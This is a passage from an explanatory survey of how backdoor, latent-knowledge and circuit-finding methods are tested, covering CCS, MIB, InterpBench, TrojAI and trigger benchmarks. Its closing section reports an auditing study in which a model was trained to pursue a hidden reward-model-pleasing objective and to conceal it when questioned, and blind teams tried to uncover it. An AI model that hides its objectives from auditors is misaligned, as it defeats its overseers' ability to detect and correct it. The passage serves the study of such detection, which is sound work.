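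$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,R_h.$$

Suppose a finder recovers 90% of short triggers and 40% of long ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 65%. If 80% of triggers in real use were short, its expected success rate there would be $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%$.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested reweighting on image datasets to which they had added hard examples. One network trained on the harder mix scored 69.1% on a test with the same mix. Reweighting that result predicted a score of 76.4% on the original CIFAR-10 distribution, and the measured score was 76.7%.

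The correction works only if the hard cases in the test are typical of hard cases in general. When the researchers also rebalanced the classes within the hard examples, one prediction was 78.8% but the measured score was 75.0%. Filtering on a finder's own failures breaks this condition completely. If the builder keeps only the long phrases that the finder missed, the finder scores zero on them, and no reweighting can recover the 40%. The method also needs enough cases at every level, and twenty networks spread over five levels leave only four per level.

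### Building cases around a method's assumption

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues provide a good example of adversarial construction in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They tested methods that try to find out what a language model knows by examining its internal activity. Such methods could help detect a model that states something false despite having the correct information. They are unsupervised, meaning they learn without being given correct answers, because nobody has a reliable list of what a model knows.

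The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity for each. It subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" texts and for all the "No" texts, so that the last word itself matters less. It then trains a probe, $p$, to give each text a probability of being true. For a pair of texts $x^+$ and $x^-$, training minimises

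$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when one of the probabilities is zero, so minimizing both terms pushes the probe to give one answer a probability of one and the other a probability of zero. Truth has both properties, since exactly one of the two answers is right. CCS relies on the assumption that few other features inside the model have both.

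Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula. Let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero, even though its output doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals. A probe can therefore score perfectly without detecting knowledge, but the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe.

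Researchers tested unsupervised methods by adding distracting features to the data. In one experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The methods had done well on the original prompts, but their accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance. Two standard methods that look for the main division in the data separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. CCS did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

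Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real data is unlikely to contain anything like that, so they tried a more natural test. They told the model that a character called Alice was an expert on film reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new questions about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

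A probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained with the correct answers worked well in every experiment, so the task was possible and the model's internal activity still contained the information. The unsupervised methods had found something else.

It is debatable what the probes picked up. The prompt that gave Alice's opinion also included a statement that everyone copies her answers, so her opinion was a reasonable guess at how the text would continue. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end. Under either explanation, the probes had not found the model's knowledge of the review. One later model followed Alice clearly only when she repeated her opinion several times, so the strength of a distraction matters as well as its type.

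*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by grouping similar pairs of texts and adjusting each group separately, which should remove features such as Alice's opinion. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair on some of its own harder data, along with many other methods, and found no reliable method.

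### Choosing what goes into the test

The team's written claim limits how hard the cases may be. The claim covers phrases of up to eight tokens. A test on a twelve-token phrase may show where the finder stops working, but its result should not count towards the main score.

The builder should vary one difficulty at a time. Canavan and colleagues gave methods pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one of the two at random with a distracting feature. When the feature was a character's agreement, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. Each version differed from the original data in only one way, so the cause of each drop is fairly clear. If a builder lengthens the phrase, poisons fewer training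 examples and switches to a new model all at once, nobody will know which change made the discovery method fail.

The test also needs ordinary cases, partly because a builder's guess about what is difficult can be wrong. Canavan and colleagues expected CCS to struggle when its training set contained only incorrect solutions, but it did at least as well as on a balanced set. It did much worse when all the solutions were correct. For a trigger finder, a builder can check such a guess by making each hard network in two versions, one with the supposed difficulty removed.

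Control cases can match the planted cases in what the network memorises, as well as in training settings. For a trigger finder, one useful control is a network whose training data contains a rare phrase as often as a backdoored network's data contains its trigger, but always with normal answers. A finder that reports this phrase is detecting memorised text, whether or not the text changes the network's behaviour.

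Canavan and colleagues ran into the problem of mismatched controls. They mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, and wanted the methods to be less confident about the opinions. All the unsupervised methods were about equally confident on both. But the two kinds of text looked so different that some methods separated them by source, which made the results harder to interpret.

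A task with no discoverable answer is another useful control. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. A higher score would have suggested that the answers had leaked.

Finally, the builder should check that a trivial method fails. Nie and colleagues ran models that saw only the second sentence of each example, and these did poorly on their tests, so that sentence alone was not enough to find the answer. Farquhar and colleagues compared each method with a probe whose settings were random. The equivalent for a trigger finder might be a program that samples text from the network and returns the most frequent unusual phrase. If that program finds 12 of 20 triggers, a finder that gets 15 is only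 three triggers better than a trivial method.

### How many successes are enough?

If a finder succeeds on ten new networks out of ten, its true success rate could still be well below 100%. The usual two-sided 95% interval leaves out any rate so low that a result this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time. With independent networks, the chance of ten successes is $p^{10}$, so the lower bound is

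$$p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69.$$

The team claimed in writing that the success rate was at least 70%. Ten successes in ten cases are just too few to support this claim. Eleven in eleven are enough, with a lower bound of about 72%, but eighteen in twenty are not, because the lower bound is about 68%. These bounds are tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality because they use exact binomial probabilities.

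When a finder misses nothing, a quick rule gives an upper bound on its true miss rate, $m$. The chance of no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-m)^n$, and setting this equal to 5% gives $m \approx 3/n$. A finder with no misses in 60 cases could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 5%. This bound is one-sided, so it is slightly less cautious than the interval above. The approximation is rough for small tests, giving 30% for ten cases when the exact figure is 26%.

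All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained share 14 behaviours, with four models for each. An agent that recognises flattery in one model will probably recognise it in the others. If $m$ models share each behaviour and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

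With a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models count as $56/2.5 \approx 22$ independent cases. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the count would be 14 at a correlation of 1 and 56 at 0. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. Repeated runs measure success on those models more precisely, but they don't add behaviours. A builder who can make 56 models would do better to plant 28 behaviours in two models each, which would count as about 37 independent cases at the same correlation.

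The number of cases needed also depends on how hard they are. Bowman and Dahl note that a test of a few thousand examples can usually distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Nobody is likely to build thousands of backdoored networks to separate two excellent finders, so making the networks harder usually takes less work.

### Comparing two finders on the same networks

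A team that wants to know which of two frozen finders is better should run both on the same networks. Only networks that exactly one of them solves help to show which is better. If the finders are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves such a network.

Suppose finder A solves 16 of 20 networks and finder B solves 10. Those totals could come from very different results:

| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
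|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3% |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 18% |

In the first row, A wins all six networks that separate the finders, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. In the second row, B wins four of the fourteen networks that separate them, so A's lead could easily be luck. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of twenty would give about a 10% chance of such a lead between equally good finders in both rows. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every network as well as the totals. They also need to choose the networks without looking at either finder's failures, or the comparison will not be fair.

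### Why false findings need their own rate

Clean networks, like the empty box in the LHC Olympics, expose a finder that reports a discovery every time. The builder should state separately how often the finder flags them. Counting the wrong phrases it returns for backdoored networks also helps, because somebody would have to investigate each one.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many of a finder's alarms are false. Suppose a finder detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean networks. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 92.5% of the time. But if someone scans 10,000 networks, of which 100 have backdoors, the finder correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

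Supporting even the 5% figure takes 59 clean networks with no false alarms, or 93 with one. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the scan of 10,000 networks would produce only about ten false alarms alongside the 90 real ones, but showing that a finder is this reliable would take about 3,000 clean networks with no false alarms.

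## How are circuit-finding methods tested beyond familiar circuits?

A builder can plant a trigger by training a network to respond to a chosen phrase. Planting a circuit is harder, because the builder has to control how the network reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Developers of circuit finders have therefore mostly worked on a few ordinary networks in which researchers had already traced a circuit by hand. One of the most popular tasks is the Mary-and-John task, indirect object identification (IOI).

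### Patching Mary and John

Researchers use activation patching to find the components that lead the model to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They run the model on a contrasting prompt, called a counterfactual, such as the same sentence ending in "Bob gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They then rerun the original prompt but overwrite one component's activity with its value from the Bob prompt. If the model loses its preference for "Mary", that component helped produce it. If the preference survives, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may do the same job.

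Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment shows how the model picks "Mary" over a random name, rather than how it comes to say "Mary" at all.

Patching every connection separately takes one run per connection, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

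$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the activity of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the derivative measures how strongly the preference for the right answer, $m$, responds to the input of $v$. This treats the response as a straight line, which is often wrong, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts. ACDC, a slower method, deletes connections one at a time and makes a deletion permanent if the model's performance stays within a set tolerance.

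IOI is popular partly because even small models do it well and new methods have a published circuit to compare with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts 26 attention heads in that circuit, eight more than the version Haklay and colleagues used. Another reason for IOI's popularity, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that it comes with ready-made pairs of prompts. Researchers who want to study other data usually have to construct the pairs themselves.

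New methods still start with the familiar tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses IOI and Greater-Than (in which a model must complete a year so that it is later than the one it has just read) because earlier papers had used them. This makes a single paper's comparison fairer, but when a whole field does it, methods keep being tested on known cases. Mueller and colleagues warn that this can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods improve on a few kinds of example but not on others.

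### Starting from a known circuit

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program written in the language RASP into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It sets the network's weights from the program, without any training, so the builder knows which components do what. The builder can then score a circuit finder by how many of the relevant components it returns and how many irrelevant ones it adds.

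Compiled networks, however, are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that these networks never store several features in overlapping activity, which trained networks seem to do. A circuit-finding method could do well on a compiled network just by ignoring everything that is zero.

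Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of networks that are each trained to follow a specified circuit. They used a method called interchange intervention training, which could, for example, train a network to follow an addition program. When the program adds 17 and 25, it carries a one. Replacing that one with the zero carried in 30 + 47 changes the program's answer from 42 to 32. The builder assigns one part of the network to the carry, makes the same swap there, and trains the network until it also answers 32.

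Training on these swaps alone can produce a network whose assigned part behaves correctly while some other part also affects the answer, which makes the specified circuit incomplete. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activity of unassigned parts and penalised the network if its answer changed. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data.

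The collection has 86 networks. All but one follow Tracr programs, and the other follows a simplified IOI circuit. In that circuit, one head detects the repeated name, another marks it for suppression, and a third raises the score of every other name. On the 16 main networks, ACDC clearly beat a method that selects whole components instead of connections. Earlier tests had left it unclear which of the two was better. EAP did badly, but EAP-IG did well.

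These networks are more realistic than compiled ones. Their weight distribution is much closer to that of ordinarily trained networks. In 11 randomly chosen cases, they also responded more like naturally trained networks than compiled ones did when the parts that ACDC rejected were removed. But they are tiny, with at most four heads per layer, and each performs only one task. A language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks, which is a large part of why its circuits are hard to find.

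Even when a circuit is specified, the right answer can depend on which connections are counted as part of it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted ten InterpBench circuits from lists of components into lists of connections. One circuit had 30 connections in its published graph, but they had to keep 587 to reproduce what its components did. A finder that returned exactly those 30 would be perfect when judged against the published graph, but would have found only about 5% of the 587. Benchmark designers therefore have to publish their rule for which connections count before anyone runs a finder.

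### MIB's tasks and data

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mainly tests circuit finders on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. It uses IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and adds two kinds of multiple-choice question because these had been studied less. One kind includes the answer in the question, for example by saying that a box is brown and then asking for its colour. The other comes from ARC, a collection of school science questions divided into an easy set and a challenging set.

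MIB uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where "B" stands for billion parameters. It leaves out most pairs in which the model cannot do the task, because a circuit for such a task would explain little. GPT-2, for instance, gets only 6% of the colour questions right. Eleven pairs remain, and MIB also includes a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained in the InterpBench style to follow a known IOI circuit.

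Each task has four sets of data. Developers find circuits on the training set, adjust their methods on the validation set, and can check their progress on a public test set. The organisers keep the private test set.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
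| Colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

A team enters by uploading either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine circuits that keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. The organisers then run these circuits on the private test set. They never run the team's method, so the procedure doesn't prevent a team from changing its method for each model and task.

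### One curve, two scores

MIB measures the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the right answer, measured in logits, the raw scores a network gives words before converting them to probabilities. To calculate $m(C)$, the organisers leave the circuit intact and patch everything else with activity from the counterfactual. For $m(\varnothing)$, they patch the whole network. If the preference for Mary is 5 in the intact model, 1 in the fully patched model and 4 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$.

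A single circuit's score depends on how large the finder was allowed to make it. MIB therefore plots faithfulness against circuit size and summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

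where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. In practice, the organisers join the measured points with straight lines. Here are two invented finders:

| Share of connections kept | Finder A | Finder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | **1.06** | **0.90** |
| **CMD** | **0.26** | **0.10** |

Finder A scores better on CPR because its half-size circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because it left out components that favor the wrong name. Finder B scores better on CMD because its circuits behave like the model. CPR is suited to finding what helps a model do a task, while CMD is suited to finding everything the model does, including its mistakes. The difference between a circuit and its model can be large. On IOI in Gemma, one method's CPR was 3.20, so its circuits favored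 the right name about three times as strongly as Gemma did, on average.

Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits, even though a circuit with 1% of a model's connections is much easier for a person to study than one with 20%. Half of MIB's curve lies between 50% and 100% of the connections, where it is a straight line from the last submitted circuit to the full model. A finder that recovers nothing would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is roughly what MIB's random circuits score. A finder whose circuits are useless up to 1% of the connections and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as nearly all the best scores on IOI.

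### Which methods led?

Mueller and colleagues found that the version of EAP-IG that varies only the model's input between the two prompts did best on average by both measures. Its CMD on the private IOI test was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models. In Llama it was 0.01 on arithmetic too, but 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.10 on ARC Easy and 0.22 on ARC Challenge. So within this one model, the method did much better on the two familiar tasks. Developers may have tuned methods to such tasks, or multiple-choice questions may require a more complicated computation, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

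If EAP-IG led the older EAP mainly because it was tuned to IOI, it should lose much of that lead on the multiple-choice tasks. Across the six combinations for these tasks, EAP-IG had a better CMD than EAP in three and a worse one in two on the private test. On the public test, it was better in only one and worse in three. These results are too close to show whether EAP-IG kept its lead.

A method can get a nearly perfect faithfulness score on the most familiar model and still do poorly at finding a known circuit for a similar task. Patching each connection exactly had the best CMD on GPT-2's private IOI test, at 0.01. On the small network with the known IOI circuit, its AUROC (the chance of ranking a true connection above a false one) was 0.28, worse than MIB's random scores at 0.44. EAP, which estimates the effects of patching, got 0.73. Mueller and colleagues gave exact patching fewer examples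 because it is so slow, and one network is too few to rank methods.

Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reported the results of a competition on MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and did best on CPR. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did best on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded there was no clear winner.

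They also describe the gains as notable, but the CMD scores hardly support that. Their report compares the submissions' private-test scores with baseline figures that match MIB's public-test results. The best submission had a better CMD than MIB's private-test baselines in only two of the nine combinations that any team entered, by 0.01 each time. Some CPR gains were larger, such as 2.39 against 2.04 for IOI in Llama.

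Two methods did extremely well on a familiar case but badly when the model or the task changed. The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. The sign-checking method that led on CMD scored 0.01 on IOI in Llama but 0.45 on the colour questions in the same model, where the best baseline scored 0.12. Limited computing time may have contributed, since the teams left many combinations blank.

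Researchers have continued to test new methods on MIB. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scored about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on MIB's prompts for IOI and the colour questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied the colour questions and both parts of ARC. MIB's organisers had picked the colour questions and ARC because researchers had not studied them, but within a year or so these tasks were becoming familiar.

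Another MIB track tests methods that look for a single variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Methods did no better than chance at finding this variable in Gemma and only slightly better than chance in Llama, though Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not contain it. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods, which did well in the competition, may be powerful enough to find variables that a model does not use.

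### New names in the same sentence

MIB divides its IOI sentence templates, first names, objects and places into four separate groups, so a circuit that only worked on sentences about Mary, John and a drink would fail on the private set. None of the leading circuits failed, and EAP-IG's CMD was the same to two decimal places on the public and private IOI tests in every model.

This is good evidence that the circuits work for new sentences. But the developers know the model and the task, so the private set contains held-out items rather than held-out cases. It doesn't protect against a method that suits IOI, and it protects little against one that suits GPT-2, because anyone can download all four models.

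In one surprising result, EAP-IG's CPR on ARC Challenge in Llama fell from 0.98 on the public test to 0.31 on the private test, which is close to random, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. The other three forms of edge attribution also lost most of their CPR. Because all four fell together, the cause seems more likely to be harder questions or a fault in the evaluation than overfitting by one method.

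A circuit can also fail on a different task in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studied pairs of tasks in Llama, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections as each circuit. A circuit found on one task was not faithful to the other, but a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two was faithful to both. The circuit a method finds therefore depends heavily on the examples it is given, and testing on more examples of the same kind cannot reveal this.

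### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. Researchers can use activity from another prompt, as MIB does, or averages or zeros. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that this choice strongly affects faithfulness scores. Seth and colleagues, who cite that work, note that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

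Geng and colleagues measured how often such a score leads researchers to the wrong circuit. Four of their 14 tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, had published circuits in pretrained language models, and the other ten came from InterpBench. They ran four methods 30 times each on every task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. This gave 1,680 circuits, each matched in size to the known or published circuit for its task.

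They then compared pairs of circuits that the same method had found for the same task. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, as the closeness of its output probabilities to the model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than they counted valid years instead.) The score misranked a pair if it preferred the circuit that did worse on the new prompts. For the four pretrained-model tasks, the results were:

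| Method | Misranked, activity from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% | 4.07 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% | 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% | 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% | 11.75 points |

The loss is the average difference in performance on the new prompts among misranked pairs. The 11.75-point figure therefore applies only to misranked Edge-SP pairs on these four tasks with zeros as the replacement, and is not the usual loss from relying on a faithfulness score.

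With activity from other prompts, the losses were under two points. On a test of 100 prompts, that is one or two answers, so sampling noise probably explains some of the reversals. The results with zeros are less likely to be noise, but the test on new prompts used activity from other prompts, which puts any score based on zeros at a disadvantage.

Geng and colleagues also ran a test without discovery methods, editing the known or published circuits directly. They swapped some components for others without changing the circuit's size, then compared the resulting circuits. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activity came from other prompts. When activity was replaced with zeros, it misranked 53.4%, with an average loss of about 26 points. A better search would not fix these errors, because the better circuit was already available and faithfulness ranked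 it lower.

They attribute the misrankings to the replacement, which changes the signals a circuit normally receives from the rest of the network. A circuit may therefore score well because it copes with strange inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the score then ranked the better circuit first on both the validation prompts and the new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that a restoration that works can nearly always be found, not that a typical one works. Restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself.

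Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their experiments therefore show that faithfulness can disagree with behaviour, but not how often choosing circuits by faithfulness leads to the wrong mechanism. Hand-traced circuits are not a sure standard for judging this either. The published circuit for one task, completing documentation for Python code, agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and circuits from three of the four methods agreed slightly more often on average.

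The same experiments show that a finder's quality can vary greatly between cases. Circuits from EAP agreed with the model on more than 95% of answers for eight of the ten InterpBench networks, but on only 59% and 26% for the other two. EAP-IG was nearly perfect on all ten. A benchmark with only those eight networks would have shown little difference between the two methods.

### What would a test on held-out circuits need?

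Teams would have to submit a frozen program instead of finished circuits. The organisers would run it on models and tasks that its developers had not seen, with a time limit set in advance. A program that ran out of time would fail that case, because dropping the case would favour methods that only work on small models. The organisers would also have to supply the pairs of prompts, since these define the task.

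Some cases should be networks with planted circuits from unpublished programs. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card to train a network, so training sixty small ones would be feasible, taking 60 to 480 hours. Larger or more complicated networks can take much longer. Mueller and colleagues spent 70 hours training theirs on a faster card.

Builders could also train pairs of networks that give the same answers in different ways. For the Mary-and-John task, one network could suppress the repeated name while the other detects the name that appears only once. A finder that returned the same circuit for both would be wrong at least once, even if its faithfulness scores were high. A network that spreads its computation over nearly all its heads would be a useful control, because it has no small circuit to find.

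A method that finds the circuits planted in networks this small may still fail on a full language model, so the test would also need new tasks in recently released models. Nobody would know the true circuits in those models, so the organisers would have to rely on faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the activations outside it are replaced. They should choose several kinds of replacement in advance and report results for small and large circuits separately. If the ranking of methods changed with the kind of replacement, they should publish every ranking and not name a winner.

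## How are methods for finding hidden behaviours tested blind?

In a blind test, whoever searches a network does not know what its builder planted in it. Hidden behaviours suit blind tests better than circuits do because they are easier to plant. It is harder to keep the answer from everyone who could influence the search, and published tests vary widely in how well they do this.

### Twelve triggers in an image network

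In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label a picture "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as redrawing a picture with the texture of elephant skin, which changed its label to "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork, which changed the label to "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, but the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

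The researchers first tried sixteen attribution tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. They made the task easy by supplying pictures that already contained a patch, so the tools only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and ignores the network. Casper and colleagues single out one exception, a tool that covers parts of the picture and records how the answer changes. Without the edge detector for comparison, many of the other tools might have seemed to work, because a patch has conspicuous outlines.

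Someone looking for an unknown trigger has no pictures that contain it. The researchers therefore also tested seven synthesis methods, which create images from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer. They added two methods of their own, both developed from the one that had done best. A thousand people, in ten groups of 100, then looked at the images and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published scores for each type of trigger.

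| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method (robust feature-level adversaries) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| New variant that trains an image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| New variant that searches natural images | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images that most excite the target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR, a method designed to recover triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
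| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best method scored 47% overall, but it was very useful for objects and useless for styles. Scores also varied widely between triggers of the same type. The best existing method led 98% of people to the fork, while its generator variant led only 1%, but for a strawberry patch the scores were 10% and 69%. If the twelve triggers are treated as a sample of possible triggers, the 47% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the leading methods can't be ranked, however many people take the survey.

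The people in the survey were blind, but every method was given the wrong answer that the trigger produced. Where a trigger worked on only one class of picture, the methods that tried out their images on photographs were also given that class. The eight options also helped the people in the survey. The test included no clean network, so it could not show how often a method produces a convincing picture of a trigger that does not exist.

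Casper and colleagues tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that matches images with text and with other images. With CLIP as the judge, no method averaged above 21%. Anyone using a benchmark that relied on CLIP would have dismissed methods that people found quite helpful.

### Secret triggers and withheld networks

The builders also planted four undisclosed triggers, all ordinary objects. Casper and colleagues offered prizes on the benchmark's website for finding additional triggers or beating the published methods. In 2024 the benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to help online workers identify triggers. The organisers reported a new record, but said it was still hard to help people identify triggers reliably.

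By then anyone could look up the twelve public triggers, so an entrant could have adjusted a method until its images looked like known triggers such as the fork and the strawberry. The secret triggers guard against that but don't test much else. They were in the same network and belonged to the type that existing methods already recovered best, so four secret styles would have been a harder test.

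TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used many more networks but set a simpler task, which was to detect whether a given network contained a backdoor at all. Teams developed their detectors on networks labelled as clean or poisoned. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test networks on its own computers. Each team submitted its detector as a packaged program, and NIST ran it on the hidden networks and returned a score.

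This arrangement freezes each submission, because a team can't adjust a program that is already running on someone else's computer. MIB, which accepts finished circuits, has no such safeguard. TrojAI's clean networks also made it possible to count false alarms. But teams could submit again after seeing their scores, so they could overfit adaptively within a round. A detector could also get a perfect score without recovering any triggers.

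### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the auditing game Hubinger had proposed. They planted an objective, which is harder to verify than a trigger because many objectives can produce the same behaviour.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. The builders generated documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then rewarded it for acting on 47 of the preferences. The model also began to act on the other five, and on new preferences that it first encountered in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to please reward models,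 not just 47 separate habits. The builders also trained it to hide this tendency when questioned.

Four teams who knew nothing about the planted objective then investigated the model. They had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list any behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the habit to the supposed preferences of reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52.

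| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Passed |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Passed |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Passed |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

The hours for the successful teams count the time until they discovered that the model had learned about the invented preferences. All three discovered this by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in one of the collections they received. Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. One feature responded to text about reward-model preferences. Team 3 questioned the model until suspicious terms came up, and planned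 to search the data for them. Once the teams had found the documents, completing the list was easy.

Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours. Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so access to the training data probably explains most of the difference in results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data access, because the teams varied in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic.

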